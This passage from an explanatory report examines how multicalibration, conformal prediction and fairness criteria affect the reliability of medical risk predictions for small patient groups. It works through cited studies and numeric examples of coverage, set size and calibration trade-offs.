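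These results use a measure that multiplies each group's error by its share of the population, so large errors for a small group add little to the total. If a group makes up 2% of patients and all its predictions are 20 percentage points too low, its error on this scale is only 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004. A model could meet a limit of 0.01 and still be this wrong about Beth's group.

Until recently, the methods that reached the best rate added randomness to their predictions, so two identical patients could get different risk estimates. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, showed that the same rate is possible without randomness. A hospital can also choose a weaker guarantee, in which predictions are calibrated overall and correct on average within each group. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) proves that this guarantee requires fewer samples than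 full multicalibration, though the reduction is smaller for predictions without randomness.

### When does multicalibration help?

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on tabular data about people and another 1,700 times on images and text. On the tabular data, models that were already well calibrated overall usually needed no correction. The table below shows the calibration error in the worst-calibrated group for four types of model on data from an American health survey. Isotonic regression is a standard correction that ignores groups and fits a single rising curve to map old predictions to new ones.

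| Model | No correction | Original multicalibration loop | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.186 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |

Multicalibration greatly improved the two poorly calibrated models but did not improve the two well-calibrated ones. It helped neural networks more on images and text, where Hansen and colleagues had more data. On lymph node slides, it reduced the worst group's error from 0.07 to 0.02.

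The correction needs data from patients that developers could otherwise use for training. On mortgage data, Hansen and colleagues got the lowest calibration error in the worst group by reserving 40% of the training data for the correction, but the best accuracy by reserving only 10%. Reserving 40% instead of 10% lowered accuracy by about 2%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration need not make predictions noticeably less accurate, but their proof starts from an already trained model, so it doesn't account for any accuracy lost by training that model on less data.

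Hospital studies have found more benefit from correction. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, used records from two Boston emergency departments to predict which patients would need admission. At the larger one, with 160,016 visits, the average calibration error across combinations of race, ethnicity and gender was 0.083. Correcting for each characteristic separately reduced it to 0.074, and correcting for the combinations reduced it to 0.065. Neither correction changed overall accuracy much.

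The improvement is less certain for the smallest group. American Indian and Alaska Native men made up 0.1% of visits, or about 160, half of which would be in the test data. Their calibration error was 0.119 with separate corrections and 0.097 (interval 0.033 to 0.159) with combined ones. With ten bins and 80 visits, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of roughly 0.10 by chance. The remaining error may therefore be mostly noise, but a real error of several percentage points could go unnoticed.

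Corrections may also remain useful when a model moves to a new population. *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025) describes models corrected so that the average prediction was right in each group, then tested on people from other places and periods and on migrants. The average gap between predicted and observed rates across groups was 71.8% smaller than without the correction. Such corrections address part of what Barreñada and colleagues call applicability uncertainty, which ordinary intervals leave out.

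### When nobody recorded the group

Group recalibration and partial pooling both require data on which group each patient belongs to. Hospitals may not have recorded this, patients may prefer not to say, and the law sometimes forbids collecting the information or using it in a prediction.

Some organisations infer the missing labels from other features. This works badly for small groups, even when the inference is fairly accurate. Suppose a program correctly flags 90% of the 200 patients in Beth's group but also flags 5% of the other 9,800. It flags 670 patients, of whom only 180 belong to the group. About 25% of the flagged patients fall ill, so the hospital would raise their predictions from 20% to 25%, far short of the 40% that would be correct for the group. The 490 wrongly flagged patients would get predictions that are too high.

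Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, suggest using only the inferred group labels that the program is confident about. In their experiments on five datasets, this balanced accuracy and fairness better than using all the inferred labels, and in most cases better than using the true labels. However, they aimed for similar rates of favourable decisions or errors across groups, not for calibration. Using only confident labels could also bias a calibration correction, because the people whose group is easiest to infer are its most typical members, and their risk may differ from that of the rest.

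Multicalibration can also avoid the problem, because its groups can be combinations of ordinary medical features. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that this also avoids singling out people by a sensitive characteristic, which can be illegal. Gaussian processes, distance-aware networks and ensembles don't need group labels either. But none of these methods can find a difference that the recorded features don't reflect. In the diabetes study by Coots and colleagues, income, waist size and family history together couldn't replace race and ethnicity.

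### When the group is too small to correct

Every practical version of group correction has a minimum group size. Hansen and colleagues left out groups that made up less than 0.5% of the data, and Lett and colleagues left out those below 0.1%. *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021) corrected scores for heart disease and fractures. It used data from more than a million patients for each score and required at least 5,000 people in a group, according to the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*.

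These limits prevent corrections based on chance, but they also exclude the patients for whom false confidence is most likely. A group below the limit gets whatever correction suits the larger groups that contain it. The hospital should disclose this when it publishes the model's performance, because calibration in every listed group doesn't show that the model is calibrated for patients in unlisted groups.

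Published statistics can sometimes make up for missing patient records. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* describes a model built early in the pandemic without individual records of COVID-19 patients. The paper started with a baseline model of the risk of severe respiratory infection, then used multicalibration to adjust its predictions until the averages matched the death rates reported from China for each age group and sex. It left out a planned adjustment for people with particular chronic illnesses because of doubts about the quality of the published figures. A hospital with 20 minority patients could use national death rates in the same way, provided its patients resemble the national group.

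Borrowing information from other groups can also help developers check how well a model works for a very small group. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) used a statistical model to estimate performance in each group. Their estimates were more accurate and varied less than estimates based only on each group's own test patients, particularly for small groups. As with partial pooling, the estimates could be misleading for a group that differs from the others in an unexpected way.

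### Why more data is different

Each of these methods depends on an assumption that a small group's own data are too sparse to check.

| Method | Needs group labels? | Raises uncertainty for rare patients? | A common way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial pooling | Yes | Yes | The assumed difference between groups is too small |
| Gaussian process | No | Yes | The group differs in ways that the features don't show |
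| Distance-aware network | No | Yes, if they look different | The network's distances aren't medically meaningful |
| Deep ensemble | No | Sometimes | All the networks share the same error |
| Group recalibration | Yes | No | The group has too few patients for a reliable correction |
| Multicalibration | Not always | No | The list of groups leaves out the one that matters |

Collecting more records from the group narrows the interval and also tests the assumption. Suppose the hospital finds records for 60 more minority patients, and their complication rate is also 40%. With a τ of 0.10, the interval narrows from 0.15–0.44 to 0.26–0.45, and the weight on the minority's own data rises from 45% to 77%.

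The new records also show that a τ of 0.02 was wrong. If groups differed that little, a minority rate at least 20 percentage points from the majority's would occur about 7% of the time with 20 patients, but less than 0.1% of the time with 80. An analyst could therefore reasonably defend the narrow interval of 0.17 to 0.25 with 20 patients, but not with 80.

Developers can work out which records would reduce uncertainty most before collecting them. The variance formula for a Gaussian process contains patients' features but not their outcomes, so a hospital can calculate how much each possible recruit would reduce the uncertainty. In the table above, one training patient identical to the patient being assessed reduces the variance from 1.00 to 0.50, while 10,000 training patients three length scales away leave it at 1.00. The hospital could then give priority to patients whose treatment depends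 on the prediction, such as those whose intervals cross a treatment threshold.

Each new record helps less than the last. The first 60 extra patients halve the width of the interval based on the minority's records alone, but the next 60 reduce it by only about a quarter. More records don't help if they repeat the same error, such as missed diagnoses.

New data can also take a long time to arrive. A hospital can find out within weeks whether an operation led to a complication, but for a ten-year risk of heart disease, it needs old records from elsewhere or ten years of follow-up. Until it has either, it has to choose a τ.

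## Can every group be promised the same reliability, and does that help them equally?

Conformal prediction adds a checking step to any finished model, and the resulting prediction sets reach a chosen coverage, such as 90%, even if the model is badly wrong. It doesn't require an assumption about how much groups differ, as partial pooling does, or about how similar patients are, as a Gaussian process does. The main condition is that the patients used in the check come from the same population as the patients the model will serve. A hospital can give this guarantee to each group separately, but groups with the same coverage may get sets of very different sizes. Researchers disagree about whether equal coverage or equal set size matters more.

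### How conformal prediction works

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a simple version. Suppose a skin clinic has a model that gives a probability to each possible diagnosis. It also has a calibration set of 99 patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose records it didn't use for training. To get 90% coverage, the clinic takes three steps:

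1. Give each of the 99 patients a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model nearly ruled out the truth.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be 0.85 or lower, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

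If the model gives a new patient a 55% chance of eczema, 30% of psoriasis, 10% of a fungal infection and 5% of lymphoma, her prediction set contains eczema and psoriasis.

The method works because the new patient is like one more calibration patient. If the clinic knew her diagnosis and ranked her score with the other 99, her score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, in which case her set contains the correct diagnosis. This chance is the same even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces higher scores, which raise the threshold and make the sets longer.

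With n calibration patients and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee applies to recorded diagnoses, so if doctors often missed a disease in the calibration patients, the prediction sets can omit it too.

### How 90% overall can mean 60% for a minority

This 90% is an average over all patients, so coverage can be much lower in a small group. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 calibration patients, 20 of them from a minority, and the 901st score is again 0.85.

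| | Calibration patients | Score of 0.85 or lower | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 980 | 889 | 90.7% |
| Minority | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 901 | 90.1% |

The clinic can fix this by calibrating each group separately. The minority's threshold is then the 19th of its own 20 scores. If that is 0.96, a minority patient's set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 4%. With the same four probabilities as before, the set would contain all four diagnoses, including the lymphoma.

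In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2020) call the result equalized coverage and propose it as a standard of fair treatment. They tested it on data from 9,640 non-white and 6,016 white people in an American survey of medical spending and care. A neural network predicted a score based on how often each person used health services, and the researchers built intervals around the predictions, aiming for 90% coverage.

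| Calibration | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Interval length, non-white | Interval length, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Each group separately | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |

The lengths are on a logarithmic scale, so an interval of length 2.74 could run from a score of 1 to 30, and one of length 3.15 from 1 to 46. The white group was smaller but still large, at 6,016 people, so its longer intervals probably reflect more variable use of care rather than scarce data.

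Romano and colleagues also trained a network to predict the two ends of each person's interval instead of a single value. When they calibrated everyone together, coverage was 90.5% for non-white people and 89.4% for white people. These intervals already varied in length from person to person, so separate calibration had little left to correct. Separate calibration also requires a record of each patient's group, as most of the corrections in the last section did. (Some newer methods combine conformal prediction with multicalibration to cover overlapping groups.)

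### A weaker promise for small groups

Separate calibration guarantees 90% coverage for a group of any size, but the guarantee is less useful to a small group. With 8 calibration patients, the threshold's rank among the scores is (8 + 1) × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to the ninth-smallest score. There are only eight scores, so the prediction set must include every possible answer to keep the guarantee. A group needs at least 9 calibration patients before a prediction set with 90% coverage can exclude any answer. It needs 19 for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%.

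Above that minimum, the threshold still depends heavily on which patients are in the calibration set. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, if no scores are tied, the coverage a clinic achieves follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. The table applies this formula to a target of 90%.

| Calibration patients | Standard deviation of achieved coverage | Chance that coverage is below 80% |
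|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 points | 13% |
| 20 | 6 points | 7% |
| 100 | 3 points | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 1 point | Almost zero |

If a thousand clinics each calibrated a model on 20 minority patients, their average coverage would be about 90%, as the guarantee requires. But about 70 of the clinics would have coverage below 80% without knowing it. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration patients are enough for most purposes, but many small groups can't supply that many.

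A clinic can test its prediction sets on more patients to see whether its calibration sample was unlucky, but *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that a small test adds its own noise. If the clinic calibrates on 20 minority patients and tests on another 20, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

Calibrating each group separately can widen the gap in coverage when there are many small groups. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) predicted how 4,591 American adults would answer a survey question with five possible answers. They divided people into 12 groups by race and education, with 32 to 355 calibration cases in each. The gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points when they calibrated everyone together and 14.7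 points when they calibrated each group separately. Separate calibration also made the prediction sets slightly larger.

Much of that gap is probably chance, because the test groups were small too. When Rafe and Das averaged each group's coverage over 100 random divisions of the data, coverage with joint calibration ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3%. Black college graduates, with 45 calibration cases, had the lowest coverage. Separate calibration raised their coverage to 92.5%, above the target, and added an average of 0.44 answers to their sets.

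Rafe and Das got better results from a compromise that resembles partial pooling. They averaged each group's own threshold with the overall one, giving the group's own threshold a weight of n/(n + 50). For Black college graduates, that weight is 47%. The average gap fell to 13.3 points, and no group's sets grew by more than 0.16 answers. But the compromise has no formal guarantee, and the number 50 plays much the same role as τ.

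### Why nobody can promise 90% to every individual

Even with equalized coverage, 90% is an average within each group. A patient might reasonably want 90% coverage for people exactly like her, but no method can guarantee this conditional coverage in general.

The problem is an extreme version of having too few calibration patients. With enough detailed measurements, every patient has a unique combination of features, making each one effectively a group of one. Without assumptions about how a patient's outcome relates to other people's, a clinic can't use their records to rule out any diagnosis for that patient. It could keep its promise by listing every possible diagnosis for everyone, but the lists would be useless.

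To do better, a clinic has to assume that some patients are informative about others, for example that risk changes gradually with age and blood pressure. Developers make this assumption when they choose the length scale of a Gaussian process. Conformal prediction avoids this assumption only by offering a weaker guarantee, which is average coverage over a group large enough to check.

### Skin conditions: similar coverage, much longer lists

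*Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021), from the same team as the mammography study, also tested calibration by group, using 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions. It grouped the photographs by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). Type 6 made up only about 4% of them.

Lu and colleagues measured inequality by adding up the differences between every pair of skin types and dividing by the number of types. At a target of 90%, separate calibration reduced the inequality in coverage only from 0.026 to 0.024, but raised the inequality in set length from 3.5 to 9.7. Coverage was already nearly equal, so the patients with longer sets benefited little. At a target of 50%, the inequality in coverage fell more, from 0.059 to 0.045.

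Skin types 1 and 6 got the longest lists. Lu and colleagues suggest that this happened for type 6 because it had too few images, and for type 1 because lesions on lighter skin were more often malignant (15.4% for type 1, against 9.6% for type 6). They regard the differences in length as useful information about real differences between groups. That may be partly right, but calibrating on fewer images also makes a group's threshold less stable, and they didn't separate this effect from real differences between groups.

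Long prediction sets were of little use for ruling out cancer. With every method tested at the 90% target, the sets excluded all 11 malignant conditions for at most about a fifth of the patients who had none of them. Lu and colleagues interviewed four clinicians about how they might use prediction sets. One advised against showing radiologists precise percentages and preferred a few categories such as "highly confident" and "uncertain". But no doctor in the study made decisions with the sets, so the study can't show whether longer sets help or hinder doctors.

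### Do people benefit equally from equal coverage?

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this on 600 people recruited online, using three non-medical tasks. Participants identified a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, a person's occupation from a short biography, or an actor's emotion from a voice recording. The researchers grouped the people in the photographs by apparent age and those in the biographies and recordings by gender, but did not group the participants.

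Each task had 200 participants, 50 in each of four conditions. In one condition, participants worked without help. In the other three, they saw prediction sets with joint calibration, sets with separate calibration for each group, or sets from a method that controls average length. Each participant answered 50 questions. The researchers told everyone who saw prediction sets how often such sets contain the right answer.

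Cresswell and colleagues measured the benefit for each group as an odds ratio, the odds of a correct answer with the sets divided by the odds without them. With separate calibration, the ratio was 1.37 for photographs of younger people and 0.91 for photographs of older people. If participants got 70% right on their own, those ratios would mean 76% and 68% with the sets. The largest ratio of benefits between any two age groups was therefore 1.51 (1.37 divided by 0.91), whereas it would be 1 if every group benefited equally.

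| Task | Calibration | Largest gap in coverage (points) | Largest gap in set length (answers) | Largest ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Joint | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Separate | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Joint | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Separate | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Recordings | Joint | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Recordings | Separate | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

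In all three tasks, separate calibration made coverage more equal but made set sizes and benefits less equal. Cresswell and colleagues explain this by how people use the sets, since a small set narrows down the choice while a large one is hardly better than none. When one group is harder for a model to predict, equalizing coverage enlarges that group's sets and shrinks everyone else's, so the groups the model already predicts well benefit most. The researchers therefore recommend equalized set size, meaning that every group's sets have the same average size.

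The evidence for harm is weaker than it looks in the table. The apparent harm to older people, and to people whose age was unclear (also 0.91), was not statistically significant. With separate calibration, younger people were the only group with a significant benefit on the photograph task at the usual 5% level. On the recordings, the benefit for male actors was not significant either.

Cresswell and colleagues also report no significance test for the largest ratios. Because each ratio compares the most extreme groups, chance alone would usually push it above 1, especially with four age groups. The best evidence is that the results in all three tasks went in the direction the researchers had preregistered. If separate calibration made no difference, all three would still go in that direction about one time in eight.

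Equal set lengths didn't always produce equal benefits. On the biographies, the method that controls average length gave women and men sets whose average lengths differed by only 0.01 answers, but the ratio of benefits was still 1.34, about the same as with separate calibration.

Participants could not get more information before answering, as in the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, so the trials may understate how useful a long list can be to a doctor.

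### Language models in place of participants

Trials with people are expensive, so researchers have tested only a few calibration methods this way. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the three tasks with language models choosing the answers and added a fourth, predicting a person's income bracket. 60,000 answers cost as little as $1. The table shows how far the largest ratio of benefits exceeded 1.

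| Task | People, joint | People, separate | Language models, joint | Language models, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 26% | 51% | 9% | 38% |
| Biographies | 12% | 33% | 7% | 8% |
| Recordings | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

The language models reproduced the direction of the human results but not their size. For biographies, separate calibration made almost no difference. For recordings, the inequality was nearly three times as large as among people. Liu and colleagues see language models as a cheap way to choose which methods to test on people, not as a replacement for human trials.

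In all four tasks, calibration methods with more equal set lengths tended to produce more equal benefits, and those with more equal coverage tended to produce less equal benefits. These are correlations across only five methods per task, so something else about the methods might explain them.

Liu and colleagues favor calibrating by answer instead of by group. Their method clusters answers that are similarly hard to recognise and sets a threshold for each cluster, using data from people of all groups. A skin clinic could have one threshold for conditions that are easy to recognise and another for those that are easily confused. On average, this method and one that limits set length in advance produced the most equal benefits, and the clustering method improved accuracy more. But it doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for any group of patients.

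### Gaps inside a group

Equalized coverage and equalized set size both concern group averages, which can hide large differences within a group. Gao, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) calibrated occupation predictions separately for women and men, so both had the same guarantee. Within one occupation, coverage still differed between women and men by 16.1 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues reduced this gap to 9.0 points by adjusting the scores before calibration. Within each occupation, they raised the scores of the sex with higher coverage, which shortens its sets, and lowered the scores of the other. They then calibrated women and men separately again, which preserves the guarantee for each. The worst gap also shrank in two of their other three datasets. In the third, it rose from 1.0 point to 1.3.

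If a group's overall coverage stays the same, some members can gain coverage only if others lose it. When the subgroup that gains is small, the others lose little. For example, if a subgroup makes up 10% of its group, lowering coverage by 1 point for the other 90% can raise the subgroup's by 9 points. But the developer needs enough data on the subgroup to know that its coverage is too low.

Averages of set length can be misleading in another way. Suppose a clinic sees an easy type of skin problem and a hard type.

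| | Average set length, easy type | Average set length, hard type | Share with the easy type | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3 | 7 | 80% | 3.8 |
| Group B | 2 | 6 | 30% | 4.8 |

Group A gets longer lists for both types of problem, but its average list is shorter because most of its patients have the easy type. A clinic that equalized the averages might lengthen Group A's lists and widen the real difference. Gao and colleagues found many such reversals in their data, and most of the stronger ones disappeared when they reweighted the groups to make them comparable.

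For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the most dangerous gap in reliability may be between patients who have the disease and patients who don't. If 10% of a group have a disease, a clinic can list only "no disease" for every member and reach exactly 90% coverage while missing every patient who is ill. Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to fix this by calibrating separately on people with and without the disease. Doing this within the group takes at least 9 calibration patients who are ill, which means about 90 members in all.

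*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) reports a similar problem with income predictions. A method designed to equalize coverage between women and men had coverage of about 65% for men with low incomes and 55% for women with low incomes. The paper also shows that equal coverage for groups as a whole generally conflicts with equal coverage for people who have the same outcome. For example, suppose prediction sets cover 70% of ill patients and 95% of healthy ones in both groups. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second are ill, overall coverage is 92.5% for the first and 87.5% for the second.

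### The case against equal set sizes

Making prediction sets the same size for every group can bring back false confidence. Suppose a clinic lists two possible diagnoses for every patient and tells its doctors that the lists include the correct one 90% of the time. The model is less accurate for minority patients, so their lists include the correct diagnosis only 75% of the time, compared with 91% for the majority. Because the lists have the same length and the same stated reliability, a doctor has no reason to be more careful with minority patients.

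Romano and colleagues object to forcing prediction intervals to be equally long across groups. If a model performs worse for one group, they want users to see it, because that may prompt someone to collect more data or measure more useful features. Sometimes the outcome varies more in one group, and then a developer can equalize the lengths only by making some group's intervals less precise than they could be. In their view, a developer must provide the stated coverage in every group, while equal length is desirable but optional.

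Romano, Barber and colleagues have shifted their emphasis somewhat. The 2019 version of their paper suggested that intervals with equal coverage and equal length could be seen as "a landmark of truly “fair” treatment". The corresponding passage in the 2020 version omits this. But the 2019 version already treated unequal lengths as a reason to collect more data rather than to shorten the longer intervals.

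The disagreement is partly about which mistake does more harm. In the photograph task, leaving the right answer off a list meant a participant got one question wrong, and a long list was a real disadvantage. In a clinic, leaving a lymphoma off the list can delay treatment for months, while two extra diagnoses may require only a blood test. Coverage should therefore come first when a doctor uses the list to rule out dangerous conditions. A short list matters more when every extra diagnosis leads to an invasive test, or when the doctor has no time to consider more than two diagnoses.

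A clinic could also keep the lists equally short and state each group's coverage, telling doctors that the list is right for about 75% of minority patients. This would avoid false confidence, but minority patients would still get worse information. The clinic would also need enough minority patients to measure the 75% precisely.

Only a better model can shorten the minority's lists without lowering their coverage. If new data or better measurements raise the probability the model assigns to the correct diagnosis, the minority's scores and threshold fall. Until then, the clinic has to choose between longer lists for these patients and more lists that omit the correct diagnosis.

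## Do fairness goals conflict with honest uncertainty?

Like equal coverage and equally long lists, three fairness goals for ordinary predictions can conflict: equal accuracy, equal error rates and within-group calibration. Equal accuracy means that a model is right equally often in every group. Equal error rates, also called equalized odds, mean that in every group the model misses the same share of ill people and gives false alarms to the same share of healthy people.

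Of these three goals, only within-group calibration requires the stated probabilities to be honest. Some of its conflicts with the other two would remain even if the model predicted everyone's true risk exactly, so they are mathematical. Others come from how developers train the model, and a different training method might avoid them.

### Calibration and equal error rates

A hospital has a model that predicts each person's risk of a disease as either 10% or 60%, and it offers a scan to people at 60%. The disease affects 20% of Group A and 40% of Group B. In both groups, exactly 10% of the people given a 10% risk have the disease, as do exactly 60% of those given a 60% risk.

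| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 60%, scanned | 200, of whom 120 are ill | 600, of whom 360 are ill |
| Risk of 10%, not scanned | 800, of whom 80 are ill | 400, of whom 40 are ill |
| Ill people missed | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Healthy people with a false alarm | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 72% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in each group and treats people with the same risk alike. But it misses ill people in Group A at four times the rate in Group B, gives false alarms to healthy people in Group B at four times the rate in Group A, and is less accurate overall for Group B.

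Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that explains this:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate)

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are ill. If two groups have the same PPV, such as 60%, and the same miss rate, the group with more illness must have a higher false alarm rate.

The equation helped to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both were right. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With equal PPVs and miss rates, the false alarm rate would have to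 be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. (If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 51% and 39% is an error in the records, and calibrating to those records would preserve it.)

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for the predicted risks themselves. In a calibrated group, the average prediction equals the share who are ill, μ. If the average prediction is x for ill people and y for healthy people, then μx + (1 − μ)y = μ, which gives

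y = μ/(1 − μ) × (1 − x)

Suppose a model predicts each patient's risk of an illness that affects 20% of Group A and 40% of Group B. Its predictions are calibrated in both groups, so among patients given a 30% risk, about 30% are ill. The average predicted risk could then be 0.40 for ill patients in Group A and 0.55 for those in Group B, and 0.15 and 0.30 for healthy patients. When the groups have different rates of illness, calibrated predictions can match both averages across groups only if the model predicts perfectly, giving every ill patient a risk of 1 and every healthy patient a risk of 0. Even coming close to calibration and equal averages requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates of illness.

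The proof assumes that the true risk is known for every combination of recorded features, so scarce data doesn't cause the conflict. The proof also doesn't involve uncertainty intervals, so the hospital could attach a wide interval to the 60% in one group and a narrow one in the other without affecting the result. Those intervals would be unfair only by a different standard, such as the equal uncertainty that Kuzucu and colleagues require.

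Poor information can make the conflict worse. If the model couldn't tell individuals apart within each group, it would give everyone their group's average risk. The average prediction for healthy people would then differ by 20 percentage points between the groups, compared with 15 in the example and zero under perfect prediction.

### Forcing both

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked how much equality a calibrated model can achieve. They prove that it can sometimes equalize one kind of error, or one weighted combination of errors, but never two. To do so, it replaces the predictions of randomly chosen people in the better-served group with the group's average risk. The share of people who lose their predictions is

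α = (worse group's error − better group's error) / (better group's error with no predictions − better group's error)

Misses can be measured by how far predictions for ill people fall short of 1 on average. In the example, the shortfall is 0.60 in Group A and 0.45 in Group B. If everyone in Group B got the group's average risk of 0.40, its shortfall would also be 0.60. So α is 0.15/0.15, or 1, and the hospital would have to discard every individual prediction for Group B. Equalizing false alarms in the same way is impossible. Even if everyone in Group A got that group's average risk, healthy people there would have an average predicted risk of 0.20, still below the 0.30 for healthy people in Group B.

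Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated method can reach this equality with fewer errors unless someone improves the model for the worse-served group. The result is still calibrated, but it is hardly honest, because the hospital would create uncertainty by discarding evidence, giving a 40% risk to people whose risk it knows to be 60%.

Their experiments show that the harm done by equalizing errors between groups varies. They used records from 906 adults to compare heart disease predictions for middle-aged and older people, and counted a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm. The groups' total errors were already similar, so equalizing them did little harm. On income data, equalizing one error rate for women and men widened the gap in the other. On the COMPAS data, it was impossible to equalize the false alarm rate while keeping calibration.

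A hospital that wants more equal error rates doesn't have to change any probabilities, though. It can report the 10% and 60% as they are, so that doctors and patients still see honest risks, and use a different scan threshold for each group. To bring Group A's miss rate down to 10%, it would have to scan 600 of the 800 people there whose risk is 10%. Group A's false alarm rate would rise from 10% to 78%, and the hospital would be scanning people in Group A at a risk for which nobody in Group B gets a scan, which may or may not be fair.

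More equal error rates don't necessarily give patients more equal outcomes either. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied UTICalc, which helps doctors decide whether a feverish child under two needs a catheter to test for a urinary tract infection. The 2022 version dropped race as an input and added the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever. This made the share of infections detected more equal between Black children and others. The new version recommended a catheter for 27 of 112 Black children who wouldn't have got one before, and stopped recommending one for 35 of 180 other children.

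Yet the expected value of the children's outcomes, which the researchers derived from costs, hardly changed overall. They also found no significant change in the gap between the groups, but that finding is questionable. The gap fell by more than half, from 0.0151 to 0.0068, and the reported change is three times its standard deviation, which is hard to reconcile with the reported p-value of 0.44.

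### Does fairer training make confidence less reliable?

Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) conjecture in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* that honest uncertainty could reduce clinical risks for underrepresented patients. If a network performs worse for a group but is also less certain of its predictions for that group, doctors know when to be careful. By the same reasoning, a network that performs equally well for every group but is confident in its mistakes would be less trustworthy.

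They tested this on three tasks.

| Task | Groups compared | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Sort skin lesions into eight types | Patients aged 60 or over, and under 60 | 10,805 and 14,045 |
| Outline brain tumours on scans | Large tumours and small ones | 206 and 54 |
| Predict two dementia test scores from brain scans | Patients under 70, and 70 or over | 259 and 606 |

For each task, networks were trained in three ways. The baseline ignored the groups. Balancing used equal numbers of images from each group and left many out. Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) kept all the images but gave more weight during training to errors on the group where the network did worse. Uncertainty was estimated from 60 predictions for each image, 20 with dropout from each of three networks.

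Mehta and colleagues measured the fairness gap, the difference in performance between the two groups. They then removed predictions whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold, calculated the gap again, and repeated this with lower and lower thresholds. The gap shrinks if many of the errors behind it had high uncertainty, and grows if the network makes confident errors more often for one group than for the other.

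The table shows the results for skin lesions.

| Training | Accuracy, 60 or over | Accuracy, under 60 | Gap (points) | Gap after removing uncertain predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.7% | 76.8% | 1.9 | Shrank |
| Balanced | 77.3% | 76.7% | 0.6 | Grew |
| GroupDRO | 79.6% | 78.4% | 1.2 | Grew slightly |

Balancing made the groups' overall accuracy more equal but made accuracy less equal among the predictions a doctor would be most likely to trust.

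The brain tumour results were similar for one of three measures, how well the networks outlined whole tumours. Balancing reduced the gap from 3.4 points to 1.1, mainly by making the outlines of large tumours worse. The gap then grew as the researchers removed uncertain parts of the images. For the other two measures the gap didn't grow, but removing uncertain parts made performance worse for both groups.

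GroupDRO did better on the dementia task. On one of the two tests, it reduced the typical error from 9.7 points to 9.1 for younger patients and from 8.2 to 8.1 for older patients. This narrowed the gap between the groups, which shrank further when the researchers removed uncertain predictions. Since GroupDRO improved performance, equality and uncertainty estimates together, the conflict on the skin images isn't mathematically necessary.

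### How much does the skin result show?

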